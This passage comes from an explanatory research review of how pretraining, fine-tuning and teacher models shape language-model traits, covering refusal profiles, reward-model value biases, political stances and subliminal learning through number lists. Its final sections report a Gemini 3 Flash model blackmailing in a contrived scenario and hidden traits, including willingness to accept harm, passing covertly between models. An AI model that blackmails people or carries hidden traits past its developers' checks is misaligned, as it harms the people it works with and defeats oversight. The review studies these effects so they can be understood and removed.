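The recipe leaves a detectable mark on a model's profile. By matching profiles, Chang and colleagues identified the right recipe for 24 of 50 models whose pretraining runs they had kept out of the reference set, compared with two expected from guessing. But the pretraining run leaves a much stronger mark, and the same method identified the right run for all 75 models tested.

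Even repeating a run with the same seed did not reproduce its profile. The researchers did this twice for one recipe, and the resulting models correlated with the original and with each other at only 0.844, compared with 0.814 for runs with different seeds. Graphics processors can round the same calculation slightly differently each time, and this seems to be enough to make two runs diverge. Sharing only the starting weights or only the data order made no detectable difference to the correlation.

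The overall rate of refusal depended more on the recipe. The recipe accounted for 49% of the variance in the rate between models, the pretraining run for 32% and the order of the safety examples for 19%. *Data may therefore affect how often a behaviour occurs more than where it occurs.* The evidence about how often it occurs is weaker, because the 95% interval for the recipe's share runs from 12% to 70%. The pretraining run also affects the rate enough that comparing single models can be misleading. If a researcher tests one model from each of two recipes, the recipe with the higher average rate across its six models will show the lower rate 23.4% of the time.

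The large drop between runs appears robust. It occurred in all 25 recipes, and for one recipe it also occurred at 150 and 300 million parameters and with a different set of safety examples. People who labelled some of the responses from four models found a drop of 0.156, so the judge model's errors probably do not explain it. However, all the models belong to one family and have at most 1 billion parameters. The Pythia results and Suzuki and colleagues' classifier suggest that larger models with longer training may differ less between runs.

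These figures limit what shared pretraining data could explain about two sizes of one version. A correlation of 0.80 between the refusal profiles of a small and a large model would be weak evidence for shared data, because models from different recipes reached 0.779 after the same safety training. A correlation of 0.95 would be too high for shared data to explain easily, because two runs on one recipe reached only 0.811 even when the models were the same size. Distillation would be a better explanation, since a teacher model can pass on details that the pretraining data doesn't determine. Similar *rates* of refusal at both sizes would fit the shared-data explanation better, but they are also more likely to occur by chance.

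### Different repetition from the same corpus

Refusal profiles vary from run to run, so a pattern that appears in every run of a family must have a more stable cause, though not necessarily the corpus. Vera Zúñiga (2026), in *What a Cross-Model Fixed-Point Census Can and Cannot Arbitrate About Repetition*, compared Pythia with GPT-Neo, an earlier model family from the same laboratory, also trained on the Pile. He gave each base model two random tokens, took the most probable next token, and repeated the step using only the latest two tokens. He did this from 96 random starts per model and recorded which token each sequence ended on and whether the model then kept repeating it.

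| Model | Parameters | Most common end token | Starts that end on it | Starts that settle on one repeated token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 70 million | New line | 79% | 80% |
| Pythia | 160 million | New line | 43% | 43% |
| Pythia | 410 million | New line | 45% | 46% |
| Pythia | 1 billion | New line | 41% | 37% |
| GPT-Neo | 125 million | "side" | 46% | 5% |
| GPT-Neo | 1.3 billion | New line | 54% | 0% |
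| GPT-Neo | 2.7 billion | New line | 59% | 4% |

Six of the seven models most often ended on the token for a new line. The Pythia models then tended to keep producing it, whereas the GPT-Neo models almost never did. This difference held across a wide range of sizes, and since each size is a separate training run, it is unlikely to be an accident of one seed. The Pile alone does not cause models to get stuck on new lines, since GPT-Neo was trained on it too, but someone who tested only Pythia might conclude that it does so at every size.

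Vera Zúñiga suggests that the corpus may determine where the sequences end, while something else about the models determines whether they stay there. His comparison can't identify that other cause, because the two families also differ in tokenizer, training schedule and data order. It also doesn't contradict experiments in which changing the amount of repetition in the training text changed how much models repeat themselves. The pattern is specific to very short contexts. In related work, he found that adding nine tokens before the random pair could move a model's result across most of the possible range, so the difference between the families may not carry over to ordinary prompts.

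## Experiments that swap base models and fine-tuning data

Pythia and GPT-Neo are base models trained on the same corpus, but they still differed in how they repeat text. Assistants are harder to compare because each developer combines its own pretraining with its own post-training. Researchers can separate the effects of the two stages by fine-tuning two base models on each of two datasets and checking which of the four resulting models behave alike.

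### Two base models, two datasets

Fine-tuning two base models, A and B, on each of two datasets, 1 and 2, gives four models: A1, A2, B1 and B2. If a behaviour comes from the base model, A1 should resemble A2, and B1 should resemble B2. If it comes from the fine-tuning data, A1 should resemble B1, and A2 should resemble B2. If both matter, or if chance matters more than either, the models will not match either pattern clearly.

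Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, used this design to study cognitive biases, the systematic errors of judgement that psychologists have described in people. They fine-tuned two base models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, an older Google model. One dataset was Tulu-2, a collection of conversations that OLMo's developers had used to fine-tune it. The other was Flan, which covers more than 1,000 language tasks and which Google had used for T5. They trained each base model on each dataset with three seeds, which gave 12 models. To save computing power, they cut Flan from 15 million examples to 350,000 and used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights instead of the whole model.

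Most of the tests compare a model's answers to two versions of a question. In the test for anchoring, the control version asks what share of some equipment to devote to a project, and the other version first asks whether the share should exceed 74%. If a1 is the answer to the control and a2 the answer to the other version, the bias score is

k × (a1 − a2) / max(a1, a2)

where k is 1 or −1, chosen so that a positive score means the bias that people show. A model that answers 50% to the control and 70% after the anchor scores 20/70, or about 0.29. The table gives the average over three seeds for four of the 32 biases.

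| Bias | OLMo, Tulu-2 | OLMo, Flan | T5, Tulu-2 | T5, Flan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belief bias (valid arguments) | −0.20 | −0.23 | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| Framing effect | 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.13 | 0.11 |
| Loss aversion | 0.19 | −0.09 | 0.17 | −0.02 |
| In-group bias | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0.49 | 0.19 |

Belief bias (judging an argument by whether its conclusion is believable) and the framing effect (deciding differently when the same facts are worded differently) clearly follow the base model. Loss aversion follows the fine-tuning data. All six models trained on Tulu-2 scored higher on it than all six trained on Flan. In-group bias follows neither, and averaging its scores obscures large differences between seeds. For example, the three T5 models trained on Flan scored −0.04, −0.08 and 0.67.

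Itzhak and colleagues compared the models on all the biases together by treating each model's 32 scores as a vector and measuring how well the vectors cluster. One of their measures is the silhouette score. For each model, this is (b − a) / max(a, b), where a is the model's average distance to the others in its group and b is its average distance to the models in the other group. The average over all models is 1 for perfectly separate groups and near 0 for groups that overlap completely. They repeated the analysis with about 6,000 scores per model, one for each test scenario. They also repeated it on six 7-billion-parameter models that other researchers had built by fully fine-tuning Llama 2 or Mistral on Tulu-2 or ShareGPT, another set of conversations.

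| How the models are grouped | OLMo and T5, by bias | OLMo and T5, by scenario | Llama 2 and Mistral, by scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| By base model | 0.104 | 0.066 | 0.096 |
| By fine-tuning data | 0.028 | 0.034 | 0.014 |
| By a clustering algorithm without labels | 0.104 | 0.052 | 0.089 |
| At random | 0.014 | 0.006 | −0.001 |

Grouping by base model worked better than grouping by fine-tuning data in all three comparisons, and at least as well as the groups the algorithm found. But a silhouette score of 0.104 is low. Models with different base models were on average only 12% further apart than models that shared one, compared with 4% for fine-tuning data. The base model therefore had more influence than the fine-tuning data, but most of the variation between models came from neither.

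Some of that variation is chance, and some may come from using LoRA instead of full fine-tuning. Itzhak and colleagues compared their models with the developers' own fully fine-tuned versions, which used the same base models and data (for Flan, the full dataset rather than a subset). Even after averaging over seeds, the bias scores correlated at only 0.49 for OLMo and 0.59 for T5. The check on Llama 2 and Mistral avoids LoRA but covers only six models. There are ten ways to divide six models into two groups of three, so even a perfect division by base model would arise by chance one time in ten.

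The biases were also weak or absent before fine-tuning. On belief bias, OLMo scored 0.04 as a base model and −0.32 in the developers' fine-tuned version, while T5 went from −0.03 to 0.50. Fine-tuning brought the bias out, so a test of base models alone would have missed it, but the base model influenced its direction. Itzhak and colleagues describe this as a latent bias that pretraining leaves in the model.

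### "Freedom" and "Love" in reward models

A reward model scores replies, and preference training uses the scores to favour some replies over others. Developers usually build one by training an existing language model on pairs of replies with the preferred one marked. Ideally, the scores would reflect only those preferences. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, found that the scores also depend on the original language model.

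The researchers tested ten leading public reward models, six built on Llama 3 and four on Gemma 2. The prompts were 27 versions each of the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and a similar question about the worst thing. For each prompt, they recorded how each reward model ranked words from a dictionary that psychologists had compiled and validated. The dictionary distinguishes words of agency, which concern a person's own goals ("freedom", "success"), from words of communion, which concern relationships ("love", "family").

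In scoring answers to a question about the greatest thing, the Llama reward models ranked words of agency higher than the Gemma ones did, and the Gemma reward models ranked words of communion higher. For the worst thing, the pattern reversed, which rules out the explanation that one family gives certain words high scores in any context. The effect was medium-sized (a Cohen's d of 0.40 to 0.43, or less than half a standard deviation). Among the ten highest-scoring answers to the first question, the Gemma reward models had on average five words of communion and none of agency. The Llama ones also had more words of communion (3.67 on average) than of agency (2.33).

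Christian and colleagues also used a dictionary of moral terms. Llama reward models ranked words about authority and fairness higher, while Gemma reward models ranked words about care, loyalty and sanctity higher. But for authority, loyalty and sanctity, the difference went the same way whether the models were ranking words for the greatest thing or the worst, so it may be weak evidence about values.

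Differences in preference data cannot explain all of this. In earlier work with the same method, Christian and several of the same researchers compared two reward models that one developer had trained on the same preference data. The one built on Gemma gave its highest scores to forms of "Love", and the one built on Llama to forms of "Freedom". The new study measured the probabilities that the language models themselves assign to the dictionary's nouns. Gemma 2 (2 billion parameters) and Llama 3.2 (3 billion) showed the same contrast both as assistants and as base models, so the difference was present before post-training.

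### A score for the difference between two models

To find which words separate two language models most, Christian and colleagues used a result from the theory of preference training. Suppose a developer starts from a model that gives reply y to prompt x the probability p(y | x), and trains it with a reward r while penalising departures from the starting model. The best possible outcome is a model with probabilities

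q(y | x) = p(y | x) × exp(β r(x, y)) / Z

where β sets the strength of the reward and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. For a given prompt, log q − log p is then the reward, apart from a constant and a change of scale. This works for any two models, even if nobody made one from the other. Taking Gemma as p and Llama as q gives the reward that would turn Gemma into Llama.

The raw difference in logs has a practical flaw. If Gemma gives some meaningless token a probability of one in a billion and Llama gives it one in a million, the difference is log 1,000, or about 6.9, although neither model would ever write it. Christian and colleagues therefore weight the difference by the token's average probability, which gives the mixture-weighted log-ratio:

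½ (p + q) × (log q − log p)

The meaningless token now scores about 0.000003. A word that has a probability of 0.1 in Gemma and 0.5 in Llama scores ½ × 0.6 × log 5, or about 0.48. To check the measure, the researchers trained a copy of Gemma to answer with ten words of authority, such as "obedience", and confirmed that the measure could pick out those words.

The table compares Llama 3.2 3B with the three sizes of Gemma 2 on the question about the greatest thing, using the post-trained version of each model. A positive score means Llama gives the word a higher probability.

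| Gemma 2 model | "Freedom" | "Love" | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion | 0.504 | −0.386 | 0.891 |
| 9 billion | 0.830 | −0.620 | 1.450 |
| 27 billion | 1.294 | −0.644 | 1.938 |

"Freedom" scored highest among more than 85,000 tokens in all three comparisons. "Love" scored lowest with the two larger Gemma models and second lowest with the smallest, where the marker for bold text scored lowest. The smallest model apparently often begins its answer with that marker, so the measure picks up formatting habits as well as values. The list of words that Llama favours is also less tidy than "Freedom" and "Love" suggest, since it includes "Friend", which belongs with communion.

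Extending the comparison to Llama 3 models of 1 to 70 billion parameters gave 21 pairings, and "Freedom" scored higher than "Love" in every one. The gap widened as either model in the pair got larger, with one exception when the Llama model's size increased. The 21 results are not independent, because they come from only ten models and one prompt. Even so, the two families differed in the same direction at every combination of sizes, which many comparisons across sizes do not find.

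A wider gap in this score may only mean that larger models put more of their probability on their most likely answer, not that they hold more strongly opposed values. The Llama model in the table is the same throughout, so the growth there comes entirely from Gemma. If the largest Gemma model gives "Love" a probability close to 1, a score of −0.644 means that the Llama model gives it about 0.40, so "Love" could be a common answer from both.

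### How much preference data it takes to remove the difference

Christian and colleagues also trained their own reward models from the post-trained versions of Llama 3.2 (3 billion parameters) and Gemma 2 (2 billion), using the same preference data and training settings for both. With about 77,000 preference pairs from the Skywork dataset, the difference between the two models was largest at the start, shrank over roughly the first third of training, and then levelled off without disappearing.

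When the Llama and Gemma reward models were trained on subsets of another dataset, ranging from 13,000 to 106,000 pairs, the difference between them shrank as the amount of data grew, and it took about 100,000 pairs to bring them close together. A third base model, the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, leaned towards communion even more than Gemma did. Its reward models still differed from the Llama ones at the largest amount of data, and on the Skywork pairs the difference seemed to widen during training. Public reward models that another group trained on more than 630,000 pairs also showed a large difference between Llama and Gemma, but that group used a method designed to preserve the original model's language abilities, which may have preserved its leanings too. The researchers fixed the random seeds in their own experiments, so we can't tell how much these thresholds would vary from run to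 run.

In Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025), *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models*, a crossed experiment on assistants gave a similar result. The researchers asked models what a speaker would say about, for example, a friend's disappointing cake, with eight possible replies from blunt to evasive. They then fitted a model from psychology in which a speaker chooses words by their total utility:

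U = ω_inf × U_inf + ω_soc × U_soc + ω_pre × U_pre

The three terms stand for being informative, making the listener feel good, and appearing to care about the right things. The weights ω show how a speaker trades them off. Murthy and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 assistant and an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 assistant with every combination of two preference datasets and two training methods. Both models put more weight on being informative after training on UltraFeedback, which rewards truthfulness and following instructions, than after training on HH-RLHF, which puts more emphasis on harmlessness. But Qwen put more weight on being informative than Llama did with every combination of dataset and method. Both models had already been through their developers' post-training, so the remaining difference may come from that stage instead of pretraining.

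### When the fine-tuning data decide

Stances on political questions followed the fine-tuning data much more closely. Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, fine-tuned four base models (Llama 3 with 3 and 8 billion parameters, and Qwen3 with 4 and 8 billion) on each of two datasets. WildChat contains real conversations with OpenAI's chatbots, and Alpaca contains instructions and answers that an earlier OpenAI model wrote. The researchers asked the models 550 questions on 11 subjects, such as immigration and abortion, and used GPT-4o to judge whether each answer supported the issue, opposed it or stayed neutral.

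On immigration, fine-tuning the smaller Llama model on WildChat raised its average probability of a neutral answer by 0.38, mostly within the first tenth of training. Fine-tuning it on Alpaca left that probability almost unchanged and raised the probability of a supportive answer by 0.15. These shifts match the datasets, as about 72% of the relevant examples in WildChat are neutral and 67% of those in Alpaca are supportive. All four models followed the same general pattern. A developer who fine-tuned several sizes of model on WildChat would therefore find them all cautious about politics, and the similarity would not come from pretraining.

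Later preference training on UltraFeedback or HH-RLHF changed these stances little. Across three subjects and three training methods, the probability of any stance changed by at most 0.27, and usually by much less. Bhatia and colleagues suggest this is because the preferred and rejected replies in such datasets differ mostly in style and seldom take opposite sides. When they built pairs with opposing stances, one method raised the probability of a supportive stance on immigration by 0.53, while another, which penalises departures from the starting model, hardly changed it. The scarcity of opposing pairs may also help explain why the lean towards "Freedom" or "Love" takes so much preference data to remove, since few ordinary pairs are likely to contrast the two.

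Fine-tuning on example answers also seems to account for much of post-training's effect on safety in at least one commercial model family. *SFT drives Gemini's safety properties* (2026) applied only this first stage of post-training to the pretrained versions of Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash. The resulting models scored much like the finished products on safety tests. The experiment did not swap base models, so it shows which part of post-training matters most but not how post-training compares with pretraining.

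These results may be consistent with those on cognitive biases. WildChat and Alpaca contain many answers to political questions, so a model can learn a stance from them directly. Tulu-2 and Flan probably contain little that bears on anchoring or framing, so the base model has more influence on those biases. If so, fine-tuning data determine the behaviours they cover, and tendencies from pretraining persist in other behaviours. No experiment has yet tested this by varying how much of a dataset concerns a given behaviour. Bhatia and colleagues measured only changes during post-training and left the role of pretraining for later work.

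### What else comes with a base model

An effect of the base model is not necessarily an effect of its pretraining data, because base models also differ in tokenizer, architecture, training settings and random seed. OLMo and T5 are an extreme case. OLMo learned to predict the next token, whereas T5 learned mainly by filling gaps in text and has a different architecture and more parameters. Itzhak and colleagues acknowledge the difference in architecture and leave open which part of pretraining is responsible, naming tokenization and data filtering among the candidates. Llama and Gemma are more alike, but their corpora and tokenizers also differ.

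The random seed is a serious problem for these designs because models that share a base model also share its pretraining run. In the experiment by Chang and colleagues, refusal profiles were far more alike within a run than between runs on the same recipe. A grouping by base model could therefore reflect chance effects of single runs. The comparison across sizes of Llama and Gemma is less vulnerable to this problem, since different sizes normally come from different runs and the same chance effect would be unlikely to recur in all of them. However, some of the small Llama and Gemma models were partly distilled from larger ones, so their agreement with those models is not independent evidence of the corpus's effect.

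To isolate the effect of the corpus, an experimenter would have to pretrain otherwise identical models on different text, give them all the same post-training, and repeat this with several seeds. The experiments by Chang and colleagues on refusals and by Tice and colleagues on documents about AI come closest. In both, the effects of pretraining data persisted after identical post-training, but neither shows whether Llama favours "Freedom" because of its corpus.

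### The same corpus, different habits

Most crossed experiments also use one size of each base model, or sizes that are close together, which can hide an effect of size. In *Echo Chamber*, Zhao and colleagues pretrained their models on mathematical text that included solved problems in up to three formats. The solutions in TinyGSM are Python functions, those in OpenMathInstruct1 use another style of code, and those in OpenMathInstruct2 are in ordinary language. They then applied reinforcement learning on school mathematics problems, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for any other. Because each format has recognisable features, they could count how often a model used it.

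When the corpus contained all three formats, the 150-million-parameter model switched almost entirely to TinyGSM's code within one pass through the problems. The 1-billion-parameter model switched to ordinary language, although this had been its least common format before reinforcement learning and TinyGSM's code had been more accurate. When the corpus left out OpenMathInstruct2 and repeated OpenMathInstruct1 four times, the small model again settled on TinyGSM's code and the larger one on OpenMathInstruct1's code.

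Zhao and colleagues suggest that the larger model can solve more problems in ordinary language, while the smaller one relies on simpler, more predictable code. If that is right, size matters most when a reward depends on ability, because different styles then work better for different models. A one-word answer about the greatest thing ever requires little ability, which may be why the leanings of Llama and Gemma models stay similar across a wide range of sizes.

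The data and training settings still influenced the outcome. When the researchers repeated OpenMathInstruct1 eight times instead of four, the small model also settled on that format and ended up less accurate, even though its mix of formats before reinforcement learning had barely changed. With a stronger penalty for departing from the pretrained model, the small model trained on all three formats kept some answers in ordinary language. The same model moved only slightly towards TinyGSM's code under expert iteration, which repeatedly fine-tunes the original model on correct answers.

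## Traits passed on through text written by other models

The answers in a fine-tuning dataset often come from another model. For example, an OpenAI model wrote the answers in Alpaca, and some developers use a large model to write or score the text that they train their smaller models on. Related models may therefore behave alike because one was trained on text the other wrote or scored, regardless of their pretraining data. This alternative explanation is hard to rule out because developers' own reports confirm that they train models this way.

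### Which models had a relative as teacher

The small Gemma 2 models depended on larger ones at nearly every stage. According to *Gemma 2*, Google trained the 27-billion-parameter model from scratch on 13 trillion tokens. It trained the 9- and 2-billion-parameter models to match a larger model's next-token probabilities, over 8 trillion and 2 trillion tokens. In post-training, a larger teacher wrote most of the example answers, and the models also learned to match a teacher's probabilities on text they had generated. A reward model about ten times the size of the model being trained then scored replies for reinforcement learning.

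Learning from a teacher model changes what a model learns from a given amount of text. Google trained two 2-billion-parameter models on 500 billion tokens each, one in the ordinary way and one by distillation from a 7-billion-parameter teacher. The ordinary model averaged 60.3 on three benchmarks, and the distilled model averaged 67.7. The benchmarks measure ability, so this test doesn't show whether the distilled model also picked up its teacher's opinions or habits.

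Meta's small models also inherited weights from a larger one. According to Meta's *Llama 3.2* (2024), the company made the 1- and 3-billion-parameter models by pruning Llama 3.1 8B, which means removing parts of the network. It then trained what was left to match the outputs of Llama 3.1 at 8 and 70 billion parameters. The similarity between the emotion representations of Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.2 3B is therefore poor evidence about shared data, because the inherited weights could explain it.

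*Gemini 2.5* (2025) states that Google also used distillation to train the smaller Gemini models, those of Flash size and below, as it had in the Gemini 1.5 series. To save storage, Google kept the teacher's probabilities for only a limited number of possible next tokens. The small Qwen3 models and all Gemma 3 models were also distilled, so distillation is common in the families that researchers use to compare sizes. Outsiders can learn from these disclosures that a small model had a teacher, but not which of its traits came from that teacher.

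### A verbal habit across versions of GPT-5

A developer can also reuse one version's replies to train the next. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes in unusual detail a habit that may have spread this way. After OpenAI launched GPT-5.1, the word "goblin" became 175% more frequent in ChatGPT's replies and "gremlin" 52% more frequent, often in metaphors.

The increase was larger with GPT-5.4, and this time OpenAI found that the mentions of goblins were concentrated in replies from "Nerdy", a personality that ChatGPT users could choose. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of replies but 66.7% of all mentions of goblins, so a Nerdy reply contained about 78 times as many mentions as any other reply, on average. The cause was the reward that OpenAI had used to train this personality. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI checked, that reward gave higher scores to replies with "goblin" or "gremlin"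 than to other replies to the same task.

As the habit grew during training in replies with the Nerdy instructions, it grew by nearly the same proportion in replies without them. OpenAI describes a loop in which the reward favours a habit, the model shows it more often, and the company uses some of the model's replies as fine-tuning examples. The fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 contained many mentions of goblins and gremlins. GPT-5.5 used the words more than GPT-5.4 had, although OpenAI never released GPT-5.5 with the Nerdy personality.

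This habit probably didn't come from pretraining text, since it was concentrated where one particular reward applied. It's less clear how much the reused replies contributed. GPT-5.5 began training before OpenAI found the cause, so the faulty reward may have affected it directly. OpenAI does not report retraining the model without the creature words.

### Learning a preference from lists of numbers

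OpenAI could search its data for the word "goblin", but other traits can pass through text that shows no sign of them. Cloud and colleagues discovered this effect in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) describes the experiment. The researchers instruct a teacher model to love owls, then ask it to continue short lists of numbers. A filter discards every reply that contains anything but numbers in the requested format. The researchers then fine-tune a fresh copy of the same base model, the student, on the remaining lists without the owl instruction. When they ask the student for its favourite animal, it often names the owl.

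In *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026) repeated the experiment and extended it to actors and politicians. Each student trained on 10,000 lists of numbers, and a control student trained on lists that the same model had written without any special instruction. One teacher was a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model instructed to prefer Donald Trump. Its student named him in about 78% of replies, compared with 0.06% for the control student. A simple classifier could barely distinguish a teacher's lists from ordinary ones, scoring 0.53 where guessing would score 0.5.

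The effect varied with the model, the type of text and the animal. It was smaller in the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 and almost absent in Mistral AI's Ministral 8B. It was also weaker when the teacher wrote chess moves instead of numbers. For three of the ten animals, the Qwen student named the teacher's favourite less often than the control did.

### Why a common starting point matters

Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem about why this can happen. The argument is short if we assume that the student minimises squared error. Teacher and student start from the same weights, and Δ_T is the small change in weights that gave the teacher its trait. For a given prompt, let J be the matrix of derivatives that records how much each output changes when each weight changes. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about JΔ_T. If the student takes one small gradient step to reduce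 that difference, its weights change by

Δ_S = η JᵀJ Δ_T

where η is the learning rate. To see whether the student has moved towards the teacher, multiply the two changes together:

Δ_T · Δ_S = η ‖JΔ_T‖²

A squared length cannot be negative, so the student never moves away from the teacher's change, whatever the prompt is about. If the teacher acquired its trait by a small gradient step on some loss, such as the loss on sentences praising owls, the student's step also lowers that loss or leaves it unchanged.

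Suppose a teacher and a student model start with the same two weights, and training the teacher to prefer owls raises its first weight by 0.2 and its second by 0.1. Suppose also that the numbers each model writes depend on the sum of its weights. The teacher's sum is now 0.3 higher than the student's, and the student can learn to match the teacher's numbers by raising each of its own weights by 0.15. The student then acquires part of the preference for owls from numbers unrelated to owls. In a model with different starting weights, the same numbers might depend on other weights, and learning to match them would not produce the preference.

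The theorem has two limits. If the outputs the student sees don't reflect the teacher's change, JΔ_T is zero and the student learns nothing. *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026) finds that the alignment weakens when the student sees few outputs compared with the number of internal features. The guarantee also covers only the first step. *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) points out that later steps need not stay aligned, especially once the teacher has moved far from the common starting point. *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (Kitkana and Arora, 2026) tests this with a small handwritten-digit classifier, training the student only on extra outputs that stood for no digit. The alignment stayed weak but positive throughout training and contributed to the student acquiring the trait.

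The theorem doesn't apply to most models in the same family, because models of different sizes can't have the same starting weights. It may come closer to applying to Llama 3.2's small models, which Meta made by pruning a larger one, and it applies best when a developer builds two assistants from one base model. In the original experiments, Cloud and colleagues likewise found that lists of numbers did not pass a preference from one model to another when the two were initialised independently.

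### Weaker transfer between different models

Later work found exceptions. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) ran the number experiment on pairs of small base models that shared only part of their pretraining. They compared each student with control students whose teacher had no special preference. The table shows how many students gave the teacher's favourite animal a higher probability than every control, and the median rise in percentage points among those students.

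| What teacher and student share | Students above every control | Median rise among them |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia: the same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Pythia: starting weights, but not data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Pythia: data order, but not starting weights | 16% | 1.9 |
| Pythia: neither | 19% | 0.8 |
| OLMo: the same model | 86% | 9.6 |
| OLMo: starting weights, but not corpus | 37% | 2.1 |
| OLMo: corpus, but not starting weights | 48% | 3.4 |
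| OLMo: neither | 37% | 2.5 |
| Pythia at 160 and 410 million parameters | 18% | 1.9 |
| Pythia and OLMo | 14% | 2.5 |

In every row, more students beat all the controls than would be expected by chance. Transfer therefore doesn't strictly require a common starting point, but it was many times stronger within one model in Pythia and about three to five times stronger in OLMo. The strongest results between different Pythia models often came after long training that had also made the students worse at predicting text. In OLMo, models that shared a corpus showed slightly more transfer than models that shared nothing, so similar pretraining may slightly increase transfer between models.

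While preparing these comparisons, Tang and colleagues discovered that the PolyPythias models meant to differ only in their starting weights had not used different initialisation seeds, so they had to retrain their own. The mistake probably affects some earlier comparisons of seeds, such as the one in *Copying Before Suppression*.

Their other experiments used a form of distillation closer to what Google describes for Gemma 2's post-training. The student continued passages from the Pile and was trained to match the teacher's probabilities for every next token. The researchers removed any text that mentioned the teacher's favourite animal. A preference for bears still passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairs, including pairs of different sizes and pairs of Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 models. In 13 of the 30, a teacher built from a different model passed on more of the preference than a teacher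 built from the student's own base model.

Distillation on probabilities can carry opinions between models of different sizes, mostly through the words that express them. A teacher with a preference for bears may give the word "bear" a higher probability even where nobody would write it, and the student can copy that directly. Tang and colleagues tested a version of distillation that used only the teacher's most likely next tokens, similar to a shortcut used in Gemini 2.5. Keeping between 5 and 30 tokens passed on more of the preference than keeping the full list did. But when they removed the animal names from the calculation, almost none of the preference passed from the 160-million-parameter Pythia model to the 410-million-parameter one.

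### How easily it happens in practice

Researchers disagree about which training methods allow subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes it to using LoRA instead of full fine-tuning. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found no effect under full fine-tuning in Qwen2.5, Llama 3.1 and OLMo 3 models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. It proposes that under LoRA, the student learns a fixed shift in its internal activations, roughly the same shift that the instruction produces in the teacher.

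Feng and colleagues found the same contrast but traced it to how tightly training constrains the student. After training on 25,800 lists from a teacher instructed to love cats, a fully fine-tuned student named the cat 3% of the time, and a student with the smallest LoRA update named it 87% of the time. Students with larger LoRA updates also acquired the preference when the researchers penalised large changes in their weights. Adding new lists, rather than repeating old ones, also increased transfer, though full fine-tuning needed orders of magnitude more of them. Tang and colleagues also saw transfer under full fine-tuning in a small Pythia model, so LoRA isn't necessary for transfer. Developers fine-tune on far more than 25,800 examples, but they rarely use teachers instructed to have one strong preference, so it's hard to apply these rates to ordinary training.

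Ordinary prose can also carry traits from one model to another. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That*, Gisler, He and Qiu (2026) used a teacher model with a favourite animal to paraphrase text faithfully. Training a student model on the paraphrases raised its preference for that animal by up to 19 percentage points, and the preference rose even when the text expressed dislike of the animal. *Imprinting* (2026) reports that a student can pick up a teacher's willingness to accept harm from data that contains no harmful requests or refusals.

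It is also harder to identify the kind of transfer when the training data is prose. Draganov and colleagues gave ordinary instructions to teacher models that had a preference, such as one for the United Kingdom, and removed every answer that seemed to refer to it. The preference still passed between model families, which rarely happens when the training data is numbers. According to Feng and colleagues, later work found subtle traces of the preference in the filtered answers that people and models could often spot. If so, the students may simply have learned the preference from the meaning of the text.

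### The same Gemini model with four teachers

In June 2026, Google DeepMind published a study of traits found in released models. It investigated why deleting the fine-tuning examples that show an unwanted trait had worked badly as a way to remove it. This was surprising because the company had already found that fine-tuning on example answers produces most of Gemini's safety properties.

Researchers chose three traits of Gemini 3 Flash. To measure *negative emotion*, they repeatedly told the model that it was wrong and had another model rate its distress from 0 to 10. *Date confusion* means doubting that the year is 2026, which they tested with 800 requests to summarise documents from that year. The third trait was *blackmail* in a contrived scenario where the model could use compromising information.

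The researchers then took 10,000 random prompts from the fine-tuning data of Olmo 3, an open model that doesn't show these traits. They collected four sets of answers to the same prompts:

- Olmo's original answers, which QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1 had written
- new answers by Gemini 3.1 Pro
- new answers by Kimi K2.5
- new answers by GLM 5.1

Finally, they fine-tuned the base model of Gemini 3 Flash on each set. The model showed date confusion and blackmail when trained on Gemini 3.1 Pro's answers, but not when trained on Olmo's original answers. Across the new teachers, students generally scored higher on either trait when their teacher did. The difference in blackmail doesn't seem to reflect a loss of ability. The model trained on Olmo's answers noticed the opportunity for blackmail only slightly less often than the others, and it was the least likely to act on the opportunity once it noticed.

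These results are evidence that pretraining alone does not cause date confusion and blackmail. All four students had the same pretraining and the same prompts, so if pretraining alone caused these traits, all four would have shown them. Pretraining may still be necessary, because a model can't blackmail anyone without a concept of leverage, and Olmo almost never identified the opportunity for blackmail.

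Negative emotion behaved differently. It fell when the researchers replaced Google's own fine-tuning prompts with Olmo's, but the choice of teacher made little difference. When fine-tuned on the same data, the Gemini base model also scored clearly higher on negative emotion than the Olmo base model. This is consistent with pretraining contributing to the trait, although the two base models differ in much besides their data.

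### Deleting examples and replacing them

Google DeepMind next looked for the examples responsible. When Gemini and Olmo answers were mixed at random, date confusion rose steadily with the share of Gemini answers, but a small share was enough for blackmail. The researchers then selected prompts that seemed likely to matter. For date confusion, these were the 734 prompts where either model's answer mentioned a date, and for blackmail, the 540 where either model's answer involved role-play. The table shows what happened to each trait.

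| Answers on the suspect prompts | Answers on all other prompts | Trait in the student |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini's | Olmo's | Appears |
| Olmo's | Gemini's | Largely disappears |
| None (prompts deleted) | Gemini's | Remains |

Between 5% and 7% of the prompts were enough to produce the trait, yet deleting them hardly reduced it. This is probably because deletion leaves the student with no examples of how to handle dates or role-play, so it generalises from the remaining Gemini answers. Replacing the answers gives it different examples to follow. In one test, Gemini's answers to 89 safety prompts, on which at least one of the two models had refused, were enough to increase blackmail.

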